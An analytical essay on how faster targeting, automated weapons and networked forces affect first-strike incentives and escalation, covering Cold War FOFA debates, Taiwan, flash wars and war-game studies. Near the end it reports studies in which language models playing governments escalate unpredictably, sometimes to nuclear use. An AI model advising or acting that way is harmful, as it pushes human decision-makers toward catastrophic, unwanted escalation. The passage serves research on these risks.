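The limit in this example is 50%. If a successful surprise were worth 0.8 and being surprised −0.8, it would be 20%. Faster kill chains could therefore lower the limit for years without making a difference, then suddenly matter a great deal when an incident pushes a government's suspicion above it.

Each side's fear increases the other's when both rely on imperfect warning systems. In Schelling's example, a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A side that grows more afraid will demand less evidence before it fires. This makes it more likely to fire by mistake, which gives the other side a good reason to demand less evidence too. Fast weapons probably make this worse, because they leave less time to check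 whether a warning is real.

The formula leaves out some important options, such as hiding launchers, which reduces *b*, or telephoning the opponent. War also does harm that no missile can prevent, such as the loss of trade and allies. If that harm accounts for 50 of the 60 points in *a*, even a perfect first strike can't reduce *a* below 50. Military staffs who count only destroyed launchers will tend to overestimate how much a faster system changes the decision.

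### Twenty missiles against ten launchers

A simple model shows how targeting speed affects *a*. One side has ten launchers and fires 20 missiles at the other side's ten launchers, two at each. The defences can stop ten missiles, and they stop one from each pair. One hit destroys a launcher, so if all the locations are up to date, the ten missiles that get through destroy all ten launchers.

Now suppose half the launchers have moved since the attacker last saw them. Ten missiles are heading for empty ground, so the defenders ignore those, stop the other ten, and lose nothing.

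If each launcher stays in one place for an hour and the launchers move at different times, about one in ten will have moved by the time a missile arrives six minutes after the last sighting, and half will have moved if it arrives after 30 minutes. In the last column of the table, *b* is 100 and *a* rises from 30 if no enemy launcher survives to 60 if all ten do.

| Delay from last sighting to impact | Launchers that have moved | Launchers destroyed | Threshold for striking first |
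|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 | 10 | 30% |
| 6 minutes | 1 | 8 | 36% |
| 18 minutes | 3 | 4 | 48% |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 0 | 60% |

A launcher that moves before the strike arrives survives, and the interceptor that would have defended it can protect another launcher. Losses therefore rise quickly as the targeting delay shrinks, and cutting the delay from 30 minutes to six makes a useless attack very effective.

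The results depend heavily on what the defences can do. If the defenders could choose which missiles to stop, they could fully protect five launchers, even against perfect targeting. If they couldn't tell which missiles were heading for empty ground, they might waste half their interceptors and then lose all five launchers that hadn't moved.

### How the defender can change the result

The defender can also move its launchers more often. If they stay in each place for only 12 minutes, half of them will have moved during a six-minute delay, and the attack again destroys nothing. The result depends on the attacker's delay relative to the time a launcher stays still. But a launcher on the road usually can't fire, and radars like Assault Breaker's detect moving vehicles much more easily than parked ones.

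Decoys can work without any movement. If the defender sets out ten convincing fakes among its ten launchers, the attacker has only one missile for each of 20 targets. Only ten missiles are then heading for real launchers, and the defences can stop all ten. Better sensors might pick out the fakes, but faster processing helps the attacker here only if it also improves identification.

Dispersing launchers increases the number of missiles needed to destroy them. If ten launchers are parked two to a shed, one hit destroys both launchers in a shed, and the defences stop ten missiles, an attacker needs 15 missiles to destroy all ten launchers. Ten are intercepted and the other five hit one shed each. If the launchers are spread out, the attacker needs 20. Governments often wait for a crisis to disperse their launchers, and an opponent who sees launchers leaving their sheds may think they are about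 to fire.

A fast kill chain could put the side that fires first at a disadvantage if it lets the defender retaliate quickly. Suppose the attack fails because half the launchers have moved. The defender then has ten launchers and 20 missiles, and the attacker's launchers have just revealed their positions by firing. If the defender's missiles arrive before those launchers can leave, they destroy all ten of the attacker's launchers.

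A defender could also fire before the attacker's missiles land, so that they hit empty launchers. It might have only two or three minutes to do so, and the warning could be false. Firing on warning deters a deliberate attack but makes an accidental war more likely, as in Schelling's example of the seagull.

### NATO's plan to hit the second wave

In the 1980s NATO governments argued at length about these effects. General Bernard Rogers, the alliance's supreme commander, wanted to strike Soviet reinforcements deep behind the front with conventional weapons, including the kind that Assault Breaker had tested. NATO called the idea Follow-on Forces Attack, or FOFA, and approved it as a planning guideline in November 1984.

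Rogers argued that FOFA would make NATO less dependent on nuclear weapons. If war broke out, he said, he would have to ask within days for permission to use them, because his conventional forces couldn't hold out longer than that. Destroying the second wave of attacking forces before it arrived would give them more time.

Some Europeans, however, feared that field commanders might fire the new missiles early rather than risk losing them, according to *European Views on FOFA*. They also worried that the Soviets couldn't tell a conventional missile from a nuclear one in flight and might reply with nuclear weapons. Others thought a stronger conventional defence would weaken deterrence. They believed that the threat of nuclear destruction restrained Moscow, and that starting a war would seem less dangerous if it could stay conventional. The Office of Technology Assessment, which published the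 chapter, said it didn't know how many people held these views or how strongly.

It also suggested a better argument for FOFA than the one Rogers was making. NATO needed several days to mobilise, partly because American troops had to fly to West Germany and collect their equipment from storage. A Soviet attack after a short mobilisation could come before NATO was ready. If NATO could hit Soviet reinforcements on the road, Soviet commanders would want to bring them forward before the war started. The Soviet mobilisation would then take longer, and NATO's radar aircraft would detect it, so governments would have more time to prepare and negotiate.

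This argument holds if the Soviets moved their forces forward only in a crisis. If they stationed them forward permanently, as some of FOFA's critics expected, they could attack with less warning than before. The same weapon could therefore lengthen or shorten NATO's decision time, depending on how the Soviets responded.

In 1986 European parliamentarians told the Office of Technology Assessment that Americans compared the situation to 1938, while Europeans compared it to 1914. Americans worried about failing to stop a determined aggressor, and Europeans about a crisis running out of control. FOFA would probably have helped to stop an aggressor, but it might well have made a crisis harder to control.

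### What the Soviets thought of it

In a 1984 interview, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, said that technical progress was making conventional weapons "almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction" (FitzGerald 1987, *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs*). Soviet officers wrote that precision weapons could now perform tasks once reserved for nuclear weapons, such as destroying headquarters, airfields and nuclear missiles.

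The Soviet answer was the reconnaissance-strike complex, the idea behind Russia's present use of drones and artillery in Ukraine. Vego (1990), in *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice*, gives its intended reach as 200 to 300 kilometres. It was supposed to identify and destroy a target within six to ten minutes, or possibly two with artillery. Vego lists destroying enemy weapons before they could fire as one of the main conditions for success, so the concept created a strong incentive to shoot early once fighting began.

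Soviet and American analysts each gave the other side too much credit, so in a crisis both governments would have been reacting partly to weapons that didn't exist. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* reports that Soviet analysts overestimated what the Americans had achieved with Assault Breaker. They described the reconnaissance-strike complex as an American idea, while American analysts treated it as a Soviet invention.

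The best evidence that deep strike encouraged haste is another Soviet plan, the operational manoeuvre group. Soviet commanders would send armoured divisions through the front early, before NATO could hit them on the road, to attack NATO's headquarters and missiles from behind. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* calls this a preventive blow into NATO's rear. Soviet forces first practised it in a 1981 exercise, three years before NATO approved FOFA, so they can only have been responding to NATO's tests and published ideas. They may also have wanted to get among NATO's troops before NATO could use nuclear weapons. Because the plan was for a war already under way, it is weak evidence that Moscow would have started one sooner.

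Soviet officers also drew the opposite lesson from the same technology. A defender that could hit an attacker far from the front no longer had to wait for the attack to arrive, and might gain more by breaking it up than by striking first. From 1984 the Soviet army held large exercises in strategic defence. But its theorists recognised that defending in depth required the same weapons as attacking.

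Soviet writers often accused NATO of planning pre-emptive conventional strikes. The concern was probably genuine, since it also appears in the General Staff's classified journal. The accusations alone are poor evidence of fear because, as FitzGerald notes, Soviet authors often used descriptions of American doctrine to discuss their own.

FOFA can't have caused the Soviet shift away from reliance on nuclear weapons, which began well before it. *Marshal Ogarkov on Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) dates the Soviet decision to prepare for an independent conventional war to about 1977. The main reason seems to have been that neither side could escape nuclear retaliation, though precision weapons also made a conventional war look more practical. Ogarkov thought that even a limited use of nuclear weapons would inevitably lead to the use of the entire arsenal, while a conventional war only "could"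 escalate. Not all Soviet commanders sounded as confident. Marshal Viktor Kulikov wrote in 1984 that a world war would end in nuclear catastrophe whatever weapons it began with.

The absence of war is very weak evidence about who was right. If Soviet leaders thought a NATO attack was 5% likely, they would have held fire whether their threshold for striking first was 60% or 30%. Only a crisis that pushed their estimate between those two figures would have shown which threshold they held. Neither side built its full system anyway. A NATO research group estimated that FOFA would cost $40 billion to $50 billion over ten years, and European governments mostly counted shorter-range weapons they already planned to buy as their contribution. The Soviet Union lacked the money and the electronics, and Ogarkov, who had pushed hardest for change, lost his post in 1984. The episode is evidence of what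 planners expected from fast conventional strikes, but it can't show how leaders armed with them would behave in a crisis.

### The case that speed deters attack

Schelling's model explains a war between two frightened governments, but many wars start because one government wants something and expects to win. For these cases, strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the attacker suffer afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which persuades the attacker that the attack will fail.

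Suppose a government would gain 50 by conquering a neighbour and lose 100 if the invasion failed. Invading pays off on average only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. If fast targeting cuts that chance from 80% to 50%, the expected value of invading falls from 20 to −25, and even a government with no moral objection to invading should not do it.

Fast targeting would probably hurt an invader more than a defender. An invader has to leave cover, gather its forces and move them along a few roads or across open water, while the defender can hide its launchers in woods and garages and wait. In the salvo model the attacker was hunting for hidden launchers, but in an invasion the defender is shooting at columns that can't hide for long and have to keep advancing to take ground. Invaders also tend to count on a quick victory, which is unlikely if the defender can destroy the first columns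 within hours.

A threat of denial is also easier to believe than a nuclear threat. A government that threatens nuclear war over a border province may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat could destroy its own cities. Its threat to sink landing ships or burn tanks is more believable because it would obviously want to stop the invasion. If its conventional defence holds, it has less reason to use nuclear weapons early, and Rogers wanted NATO to be in that position.

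A defender confident of surviving a first strike can also wait. A sturdy defence reduces *b*, the loss from being struck first. If that loss falls from 100 to 70 and the loss from striking first stays at 60, the threshold rises from 60% to about 86%. So a fast system that protects its owner's forces can make the owner calmer, though an equally fast system aimed at an opponent's launchers would make the opponent more nervous.

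The strongest objection is that a missile with the range to hit a column 150 kilometres behind the front can also hit a barracks before anyone has marched. West German opposition parties proposed to avoid this by relying on small, lightly armoured anti-tank units that couldn't invade anyone. Schelling's model supports the general idea. He shows that a government can benefit from visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise, because the other side then has less reason to strike. But short-range weapons can't reach an invader's second wave, so a defender may have to choose between stopping an invasion and reassuring its opponent.

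To be deterred, the attacker also has to believe beforehand that the defence is strong. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 expecting to take Kyiv quickly, but Ukraine's defence was much stronger than Moscow had assumed. A government can correct this kind of mistake by showing what its sensors and missiles can do, but the opponent can then study how to defeat them. A government that sees its neighbour building a good defence might also decide to attack before that defence is finished.

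### The network as the first target

An invader that can't move fast enough to evade a targeting system may try to disable it. Schneider's *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* argues that instability grows when an armed force depends heavily on a new capability that creates weaknesses its enemies can exploit. Centralising data and command makes this worse. As an army benefits more from its network, its enemy gains more by attacking that network first.

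The Washington think tank CNAS (2016) identified two incentives to strike first in an early version of the argument. The opponent wants to disable the network before the war goes badly. The network's owner, knowing this, may want to attack while the network still works. In the formula, dependence on the network reduces *a* for the opponent and raises *b* for the owner, so both thresholds fall.

In the salvo model, suppose all ten launchers get their targets from one command centre and can't fire accurately without it. Even if the defenders put all ten interceptors around the centre, an attacker with 11 missiles can get one through. Destroying the centre keeps all ten launchers from firing accurately, and it takes little more than half the missiles needed to hit them one by one. It works no matter how often the launchers have moved.

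The owner can make the network a less rewarding target. If any one of three centres could run the launchers, the defenders could put all ten interceptors around one of them, and the attacker, not knowing which, would need 11 missiles for each, or 33 in all. Launchers that can find some targets with their own drones would also remain partly useful after losing contact with the centres. Both measures cost money, and peacetime planners tend to favour one efficient centre over three that do the same job.

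Recent wars support part of this argument. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Iran struck data centres in the Gulf in the first days of its war with the United States. So there is good evidence that governments attack networks early in a war. But neither Russia nor Iran went to war because of these networks. Russia had already decided to invade, and Iran was already under attack, so the claim that vulnerable networks cause wars still rests mainly on theory.

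Attackers also can't easily know whether such an attack will work. A cyberattack may fail because someone installed an update the night before. The defender may also find substitutes, as Ukraine did when it switched to other satellite links, including Starlink, and kept fighting. A cautious government might therefore doubt that it could blind its opponent, which would keep its estimate of *a* high.

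### A war over Taiwan

The denial argument looks strong for Taiwan because an invader would have to cross the sea. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a landing ship travelling at 28 kilometres an hour would need between four and five hours to cross it, with nowhere to hide. Truck-mounted anti-ship missiles on Taiwan could stay hidden until the ships came within range.

Sensor-to-shooter times measured in seconds would add little here. The ship moves less than five kilometres in ten minutes, and a missile with its own seeker can often find it again. Taiwan would benefit more from enough missiles, and from radars and launchers that survive the opening bombardment. The United States ran down its munitions in the Iran war, and until factories replace them, the shortage could weaken deterrence more than slower targeting would.

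China is tempted to strike first largely because American air bases on Okinawa and Guam are vulnerable. Runways don't move, so Chinese missiles can hit them with coordinates that are years old, and this would be true even if neither side had any AI. For a study published in January 2023, CSIS ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The invasion usually failed, but most of the aircraft the United States lost were destroyed on the ground.

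Faster targeting matters more for aircraft carriers. A carrier travelling at 55 kilometres an hour moves about 28 kilometres in half an hour, so China needs very recent locations to hit one with a long-range missile. If its satellites and radars can supply them, the United States has a stronger reason to blind those sensors early. China can foresee this and may want to strike while they still work. Schneider's problem therefore applies to China as well, since its growing network is a tempting first target for American forces.

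Suppose China has already decided to invade, and its leaders are considering whether to hit American bases at the same time. If they leave the bases alone and the United States stays out, China suffers no extra harm. If they leave the bases alone and the United States joins the war with its forces intact, the harm to China is 100. If they strike the bases, war with the United States is certain, but the harm is only 60. With these invented numbers, Chinese leaders should strike the bases if they think the United States is more than 60% likely to join the war anyway.

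A clear US promise to defend Taiwan makes an invasion less attractive to China, but if China invades anyway, the promise gives it a stronger reason to strike the bases on Okinawa first. The United States can weaken that reason by making the strike less useful. Its air force practises spreading aircraft across many small airfields, and shelters and decoys would also help. If these measures raised China's loss from 60 to 80 in a war that began with a strike on the bases, the threshold would rise to 80%.

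Both governments would probably have much longer to decide whether to strike than their systems take to select targets. China would have to assemble ships, troops and supplies for a large invasion, and satellites would detect much of this weeks ahead. The pressure to decide quickly would be greatest later, perhaps after the fleet had sailed but before anyone had fired at American forces. An American president might then have a few hours to decide whether to attack the fleet. An opening missile bombardment or a blockade could begin with less warning than an invasion.

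To destroy Chinese missile launchers before they fired, the United States would have to attack the mainland of a nuclear power. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that conventional weapons may now be able to paralyse or limit a nuclear second strike, which could encourage pre-emption. Schneider (2026) sees a similar danger in digital nuclear command systems. These risks would add to *a* for both sides, and sensible leaders would treat them as a reason to hold back. But a leader who thought the other side was about to strike anyway might decide to strike first.

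American units in the Pacific would depend on satellites and long-distance links that China would try hard to cut. Giving those units their own sensors and the authority to fire without checking with headquarters would give China less reason to attack the links first. But a unit that had lost contact might then keep firing after its government wanted to stop.

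## Can automated forces escalate a conflict that nobody chose to widen?

Some researchers worry that automated forces could start a battle nobody ordered. This differs from a unit that loses contact with headquarters and may keep firing for too long, because someone ordered that unit to start. In the researchers' scenario, two countries' automated forces meet during a crisis. One side's software misidentifies something harmless as an attack and opens fire, and the other side's software fires back before any commander knows what has happened. They call this a flash war, after the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Such a war would count as accidental escalation because a fault would start it, although both governments would have chosen to deploy the weapons and let them fire without human approval.

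### From a false signal to a battle

Altmann and Sauer imagine swarms of armed drones facing each other at close range in a severe crisis. A swarm that waits to confirm an attack may lose its drones, so its programmers have set it to dodge or shoot back within a fraction of a second. One swarm then fires by mistake because a sensor malfunctions, the opposing swarm turns unexpectedly, or the software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. The second swarm now faces a real attack, and its software responds as its programmers intended.

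Such a mistake can be very rare for any one drone and still be likely over a whole crisis. If the software falsely detects an attack once in every 100,000 flight hours, and 200 drones spend 30 days near the enemy, they fly a total of 144,000 hours. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 76%.

What happens after the first shot depends on how strongly the programmers have set each side to respond. Say each side answers every incoming shot with *r* shots of its own. After *n* replies, the latest volley contains

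$$r^n$$

shots. With *r* at 1.5, the tenth reply has 58 shots, and if each reply takes five seconds, it comes 50 seconds after the false alarm. With *r* at 0.5, all the replies together come to about one shot, and the fight dies out however fast the software is. Speed determines how many volleys the two sides exchange before a commander steps in, but it doesn't determine whether the volleys grow.

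If the two sides respond differently, the fight grows only if their values of *r*, the number of shots a side fires for each one it receives, multiply to more than one. If one side fires two shots for each one received and the other fires two for every five, the product is 0.8. One cautious side can therefore stop the escalation, though it will probably lose more drones than its opponent. Neither side knows the other's setting, which is one reason Altmann and Sauer think nobody could test such an encounter beforehand.

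One argument that automated forces could escalate a conflict nobody chose to widen uses an example from online shopping. In 2011 two Amazon sellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million. Michael Eisen, the biologist who reported it, found that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its own at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised the price by about 27%. But the programs changed their prices only about once a day, so a person had weeks to step in. The price rose so high because nobody was watching, and faster programs would only have raised it sooner.

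### Where human control fails

Altmann and Sauer argue that the automatic reply is the decisive step because it removes the pause in which someone could check the first signal. During the Cold War, warning systems registered sunlight on clouds as missiles, and someone once loaded a training tape into one by accident. People caught these errors because even the fastest missiles left them about ten minutes. Altmann and Sauer both belong to a group that campaigns for arms control on military robots, and they use the argument to support a ban. But they write that this kind of escalation doesn't occur if only one side has autonomous swarms.

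Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security, puts more weight on how long people take to understand a failure. His 2016 report for the center, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as one example. Operators and automatic safety devices took several steps within 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to find that another was stuck open. Some of their actions in the meantime were wrong. If the same is true of a battle between drones, a supervisor with a veto might use it quickly and still stop the wrong thing.

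Scharre also points out that people make different mistakes, while machines with the same software can all make the same one. If 100 aircraft detect the same confusing radar echo, and each has a human pilot with a separate 1% chance of misreading it and firing, there is a 63% chance that at least one pilot fires but only about a 0.3% chance that five or more do. If all 100 aircraft instead run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that the echo triggers a hidden fault, all 100 fire when it does and otherwise none do.

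Both cases average one wrongful attack. The pilots would cause more incidents, but the software's would be much bigger. A government could plausibly blame a single shot on a nervous pilot, but its opponent would find it hard to believe that 100 simultaneous shots were a mistake.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft identification experiments with Lauren Kahn, wrote about autonomous weapons and deterrence in *When Speed Kills* (2019). GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the same research, identifies two features of these weapons that could affect deterrence: they may make operations faster, and they may reduce human control over battlefield choices. His later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, places the decisive step before the first shot, when leaders who fear a very fast defeat loosen control over their own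 weapons. He adds that people rely more on quick, intuitive judgment when they are hurried.

Competition could push governments to give machines more authority. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would do so only where events move faster than humans can react, such as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that a rival more willing to trust its machines might force the Pentagon to reconsider, according to Altmann and Sauer.

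Horowitz also considers why automation might not widen a conflict. He argues that armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, so they have strong reasons not to hand over the most dangerous decisions. Faster detection can give leaders more time by alerting them to an attack sooner. He thinks the evidence on AI and nuclear stability is still too thin to support even a weak empirical claim.

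### What stopped the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices had been falling all day. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by two US regulators, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders' computers bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

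At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer halted trading in these contracts for five seconds. The exchange had programmed it to do so when the next trades would move the price too far. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then recovered. Some shares had meanwhile sold for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The exchange's own mechanism stopped the 2010 flash crash. Altmann and Sauer credit circuit breakers set up by monitoring authorities, but the market-wide halts that regulators required never triggered. Regulators then added halts for individual shares, starting with a five-minute pause whenever a price moved 10% within five minutes.

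The halt worked because every trade in the contract passed through one computer, which could stop all trading at once. No trader lost anything to a rival by stopping, and the exchanges could undo the worst trades afterwards. Battlefields have no such fail-safes, as Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018). No shared computer controls both armies' weapons, an army that stops firing while its enemy continues may lose the battle, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

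A powerful outsider can occasionally stop a battle, but slowly. The Forge, an Australian military publication, describes how Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria in February 2018. Israeli aircraft then attacked the drone's base, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel bombed Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened. This wasn't a flash war, because people chose most of these steps. No country has the kind of influence over both the United States and China that Russia had in this case.

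In other ways, the market comparison makes a flash war look too likely. Many trading programs shut down during the crash because their data looked wrong, which left fewer buyers and made prices fall further. Drones that withdraw when their data looks wrong would reduce the shooting. Drones also run out of ammunition, while a trading program can keep buying and reselling the same contracts.

### Most weapons are slower than software

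If each side replies only when the previous attack lands, the weapons' flight time limits how far the fight can escalate before someone intervenes. The table uses approximate speeds and assumes that software replies instantly and that a commander needs five minutes to understand the situation.

| Weapons | Distance | Speed | Time to arrive | Attacks that land within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
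| Guns on patrol boats | 2 km | 800 m/s | 2.5 seconds | 120 |
| Small attack drones | 300 m | 30 m/s | 10 seconds | 30 |
| Ballistic missiles across a strait | 150 km | 1,000 m/s | 150 seconds | 2 |
| Anti-ship cruise missiles | 100 km | 270 m/s | 370 seconds | 0 |

On these figures, a flash war is plausible between drones or boats at close range, and in cyber or electronic warfare, where distance hardly matters. It is much less plausible between fleets 100 kilometres apart. Also, most automatic weapons now in wide use are defensive. If a gun like the Phalanx reacts to a false alarm, it may waste ammunition or hit an aircraft, but it doesn't fire a salvo at the enemy's fleet.

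The table would change completely if software fired as soon as it detected a launch. Two fleets could then empty their launchers within a minute, while the first missile was still more than five minutes from landing. Discovering the mistake in that time wouldn't save either fleet unless someone could divert or destroy the missiles in flight. Fast software is therefore most dangerous when it controls the decision to launch, even if the missiles are slow.

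A short exchange could also lead to a longer war that people choose. If a few seconds of automatic fire kill 50 sailors, their government may feel it has to retaliate, even if it suspects a software fault. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, warn that automated self-defence could in effect let a machine decide to start a war, for example when autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles react to each other. CNAS (2021) warns that such a war could be hard to end if people had already lost control of its pace.

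Leaders may also treat an error as deliberate. The Forge notes that Iran's leaders did so after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner. But Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later, so the case shows that a mistake can cause lasting anger without widening a war.

Losing a machine commits a government to retaliate far less than losing a crew does. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump ordered air strikes but cancelled them less than an hour before they were due. The United States used cyberattacks instead. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and no war followed. The Forge argues that both cases also show how drones can increase danger, because commanders took risks with an uncrewed aircraft that they might not have taken with a crewed one. A battle that destroyed only drones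 would probably give leaders room to stop, provided that no automated system then fired on a crewed ship.

### War games with automated forces

Political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested part of this question with war games and surveys. The Forge reports that he compared how participants reacted to losing a drone and to losing a crewed aircraft in similar situations. They retaliated less aggressively after losing the drone. He didn't vary how long participants had to respond.

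The best-known wargame about automated forces comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. A move-by-move account published later that year by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, in Japan, gives speed a smaller role.

In the game, China tried to impose its will on East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea opposed it. American and Japanese ships exercised near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. A Chinese AI system then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which puzzled the American players, who saw no point in it. After the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United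 States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first loss of life in the game. China then fired a large salvo of missiles at their fleets, which withdrew out of range. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

People had several opportunities to stop during this sequence, and they chose at least some of the main steps. The American players' confusion about the blockade and China's willingness to attack empty vessels explain the escalation at least as well as machine speed does. RAND drew its conclusions from one game, with no slower version for comparison. The game is therefore weak evidence that a flash war could happen, and somewhat better evidence that uncrewed weapons tempt players to take risks.

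RAND concluded that escalation is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. It is safest to have people decide and put machines in the line of fire, as the American and Japanese players in its wargame mostly did, but this let China choose when to escalate. A government that understands the danger of automation might still feel at a disadvantage without it.

RAND's players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. The Belfer Center at Harvard thinks senior American officials would probably do the opposite in a real blockade of Taiwan, limiting autonomous weapons because of the risk of escalation. Officials might also do both in the same crisis, limiting the weapons at first and then loosening the limits as a threat, which would increase the danger when tensions were highest.

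In early 2023, CSIS took a more careful approach in *Algorithmic Stability*, running crisis games as a randomised trial so that groups could be compared fairly. The researchers varied what players knew about how far a rival had built AI into its forces. All players had the same amount of time, so the results can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of knowing that the other side uses AI.

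### Language models in simulated crises

Governments may also use language models as advisers, and bad advice could widen a conflict even if people approved every shot. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a flash war between the United States and China that ended in a limited nuclear exchange. In their story, neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and leaders authorised the nuclear attack themselves but were not sure afterwards what had caused the war.

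*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on many individual actions and were sometimes more aggressive. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. These findings are a good reason not to replace a team of people with a model. They provide little evidence about the effect of speed, because the study did not compare shorter and longer decision times.

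An early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, used no human players. In each simulation, copies of one language model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The study tested five models in three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they chose nuclear weapons. The models date from 2023 and earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Because each turn represented a day, the simulation also couldn't produce an exchange too fast for people to react to.

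In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Nearly all of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a known final turn.

Payne's deadlines come closer to testing time pressure than anything in the other two studies, but they limited the number of turns the model had left to win, not the time it had to think. A desperate move near the end could therefore be a sensible response to the rules. Human leaders face similar deadlines, such as the arrival of enemy reinforcements, and might react the same way even with plenty of time to deliberate.

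All three simulations show what models choose when researchers ask them to play a government or a team of advisers. None included a human leader who had to decide whether to follow a model's advice, or opposing swarms whose software could exchange fire between turns.

### Experiments on time pressure

Researchers have varied decision time in some related experiments. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test used two time limits but did not measure whether participants would start a war. Much earlier, Charles Hermann varied decision time, surprise, and the level of threat in simulated international crises for *Crises in Foreign Policy* (1969). His players ran imaginary countries that had no automated forces able to fight while the players were still talking.

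None of these studies varies how long people have to respond to the same automated clash. A researcher could give every team the same report that the two sides' drones have exchanged fire, a patrol boat is sinking, and nobody knows which side's software fired first. Half the teams would have five minutes to choose a response, and the other half would have two hours.

If 60% of the hurried teams and 30% of the others retaliated, the experiment would need about 84 teams for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting the several hundred officers and officials needed would be expensive but feasible. Researchers could also tell half of each group that the sunken boat had no crew, to find out whether short decision times are less dangerous when only machines have been lost.

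## How can fast conventional strikes threaten nuclear forces?

Conventional strikes can threaten nuclear forces because nuclear and conventional forces overlap, which strategists call entanglement. A truck carrying a nuclear missile looks much like one carrying a conventional missile, and a radar that detects one will usually detect the other. An army that gets better at hunting conventional launchers may therefore get better at hunting nuclear ones, even unintentionally. It may also destroy a radar or command post that the enemy is using in a conventional war but would also need in a nuclear one. It may fire a missile that can carry either kind of warhead, leaving the enemy to guess which kind is coming.

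Destroying a nuclear force is much harder than stopping a tank column, because the attacker has to destroy nearly all of it. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of 50 nuclear launchers, independently of the others. On average, five launchers survive, and the chance of destroying all 50 is about 0.5%. Even at 99% per launcher, there is about a 40% chance that at least one survives.

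Some experts still think nuclear forces are becoming dangerously vulnerable. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press argues that better sensors, computers and guidance are making disarming strikes easier, as he and Keir Lieber had argued earlier in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). Rose Gottemoeller, a former chief American arms negotiator, warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that states may no longer be able to guarantee nuclear retaliation.

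### Detecting a mobile launcher

Satellites with cameras are poor at following trucks because they need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have over land about 30% of the time, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at once less than 1% of the time.

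Radar works at night and through cloud. But radar aircraft like JSTARS can't fly over an enemy's territory in peacetime, and a radar in orbit has to work from much farther away. Moving vehicles are also hard to pick out from orbit, because the satellite's own speed shifts the frequency of every echo far more than a truck's movement does. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites that would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. It could have imaged a given place at one-metre resolution only 20% to 40% of the time. Reaching 75% would have taken 88 satellites.

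Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, but each surveys only about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 satellites would have covered. Matching the 21 large satellites would take about 2,100 small ones, costing roughly $10 billion to $21 billion, excluding launch and data processing. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, estimated that tracking mobile launchers would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. Given small satellites, that estimate may be too high, but MacDonald's main objection is that cheap countermeasures would defeat the system.

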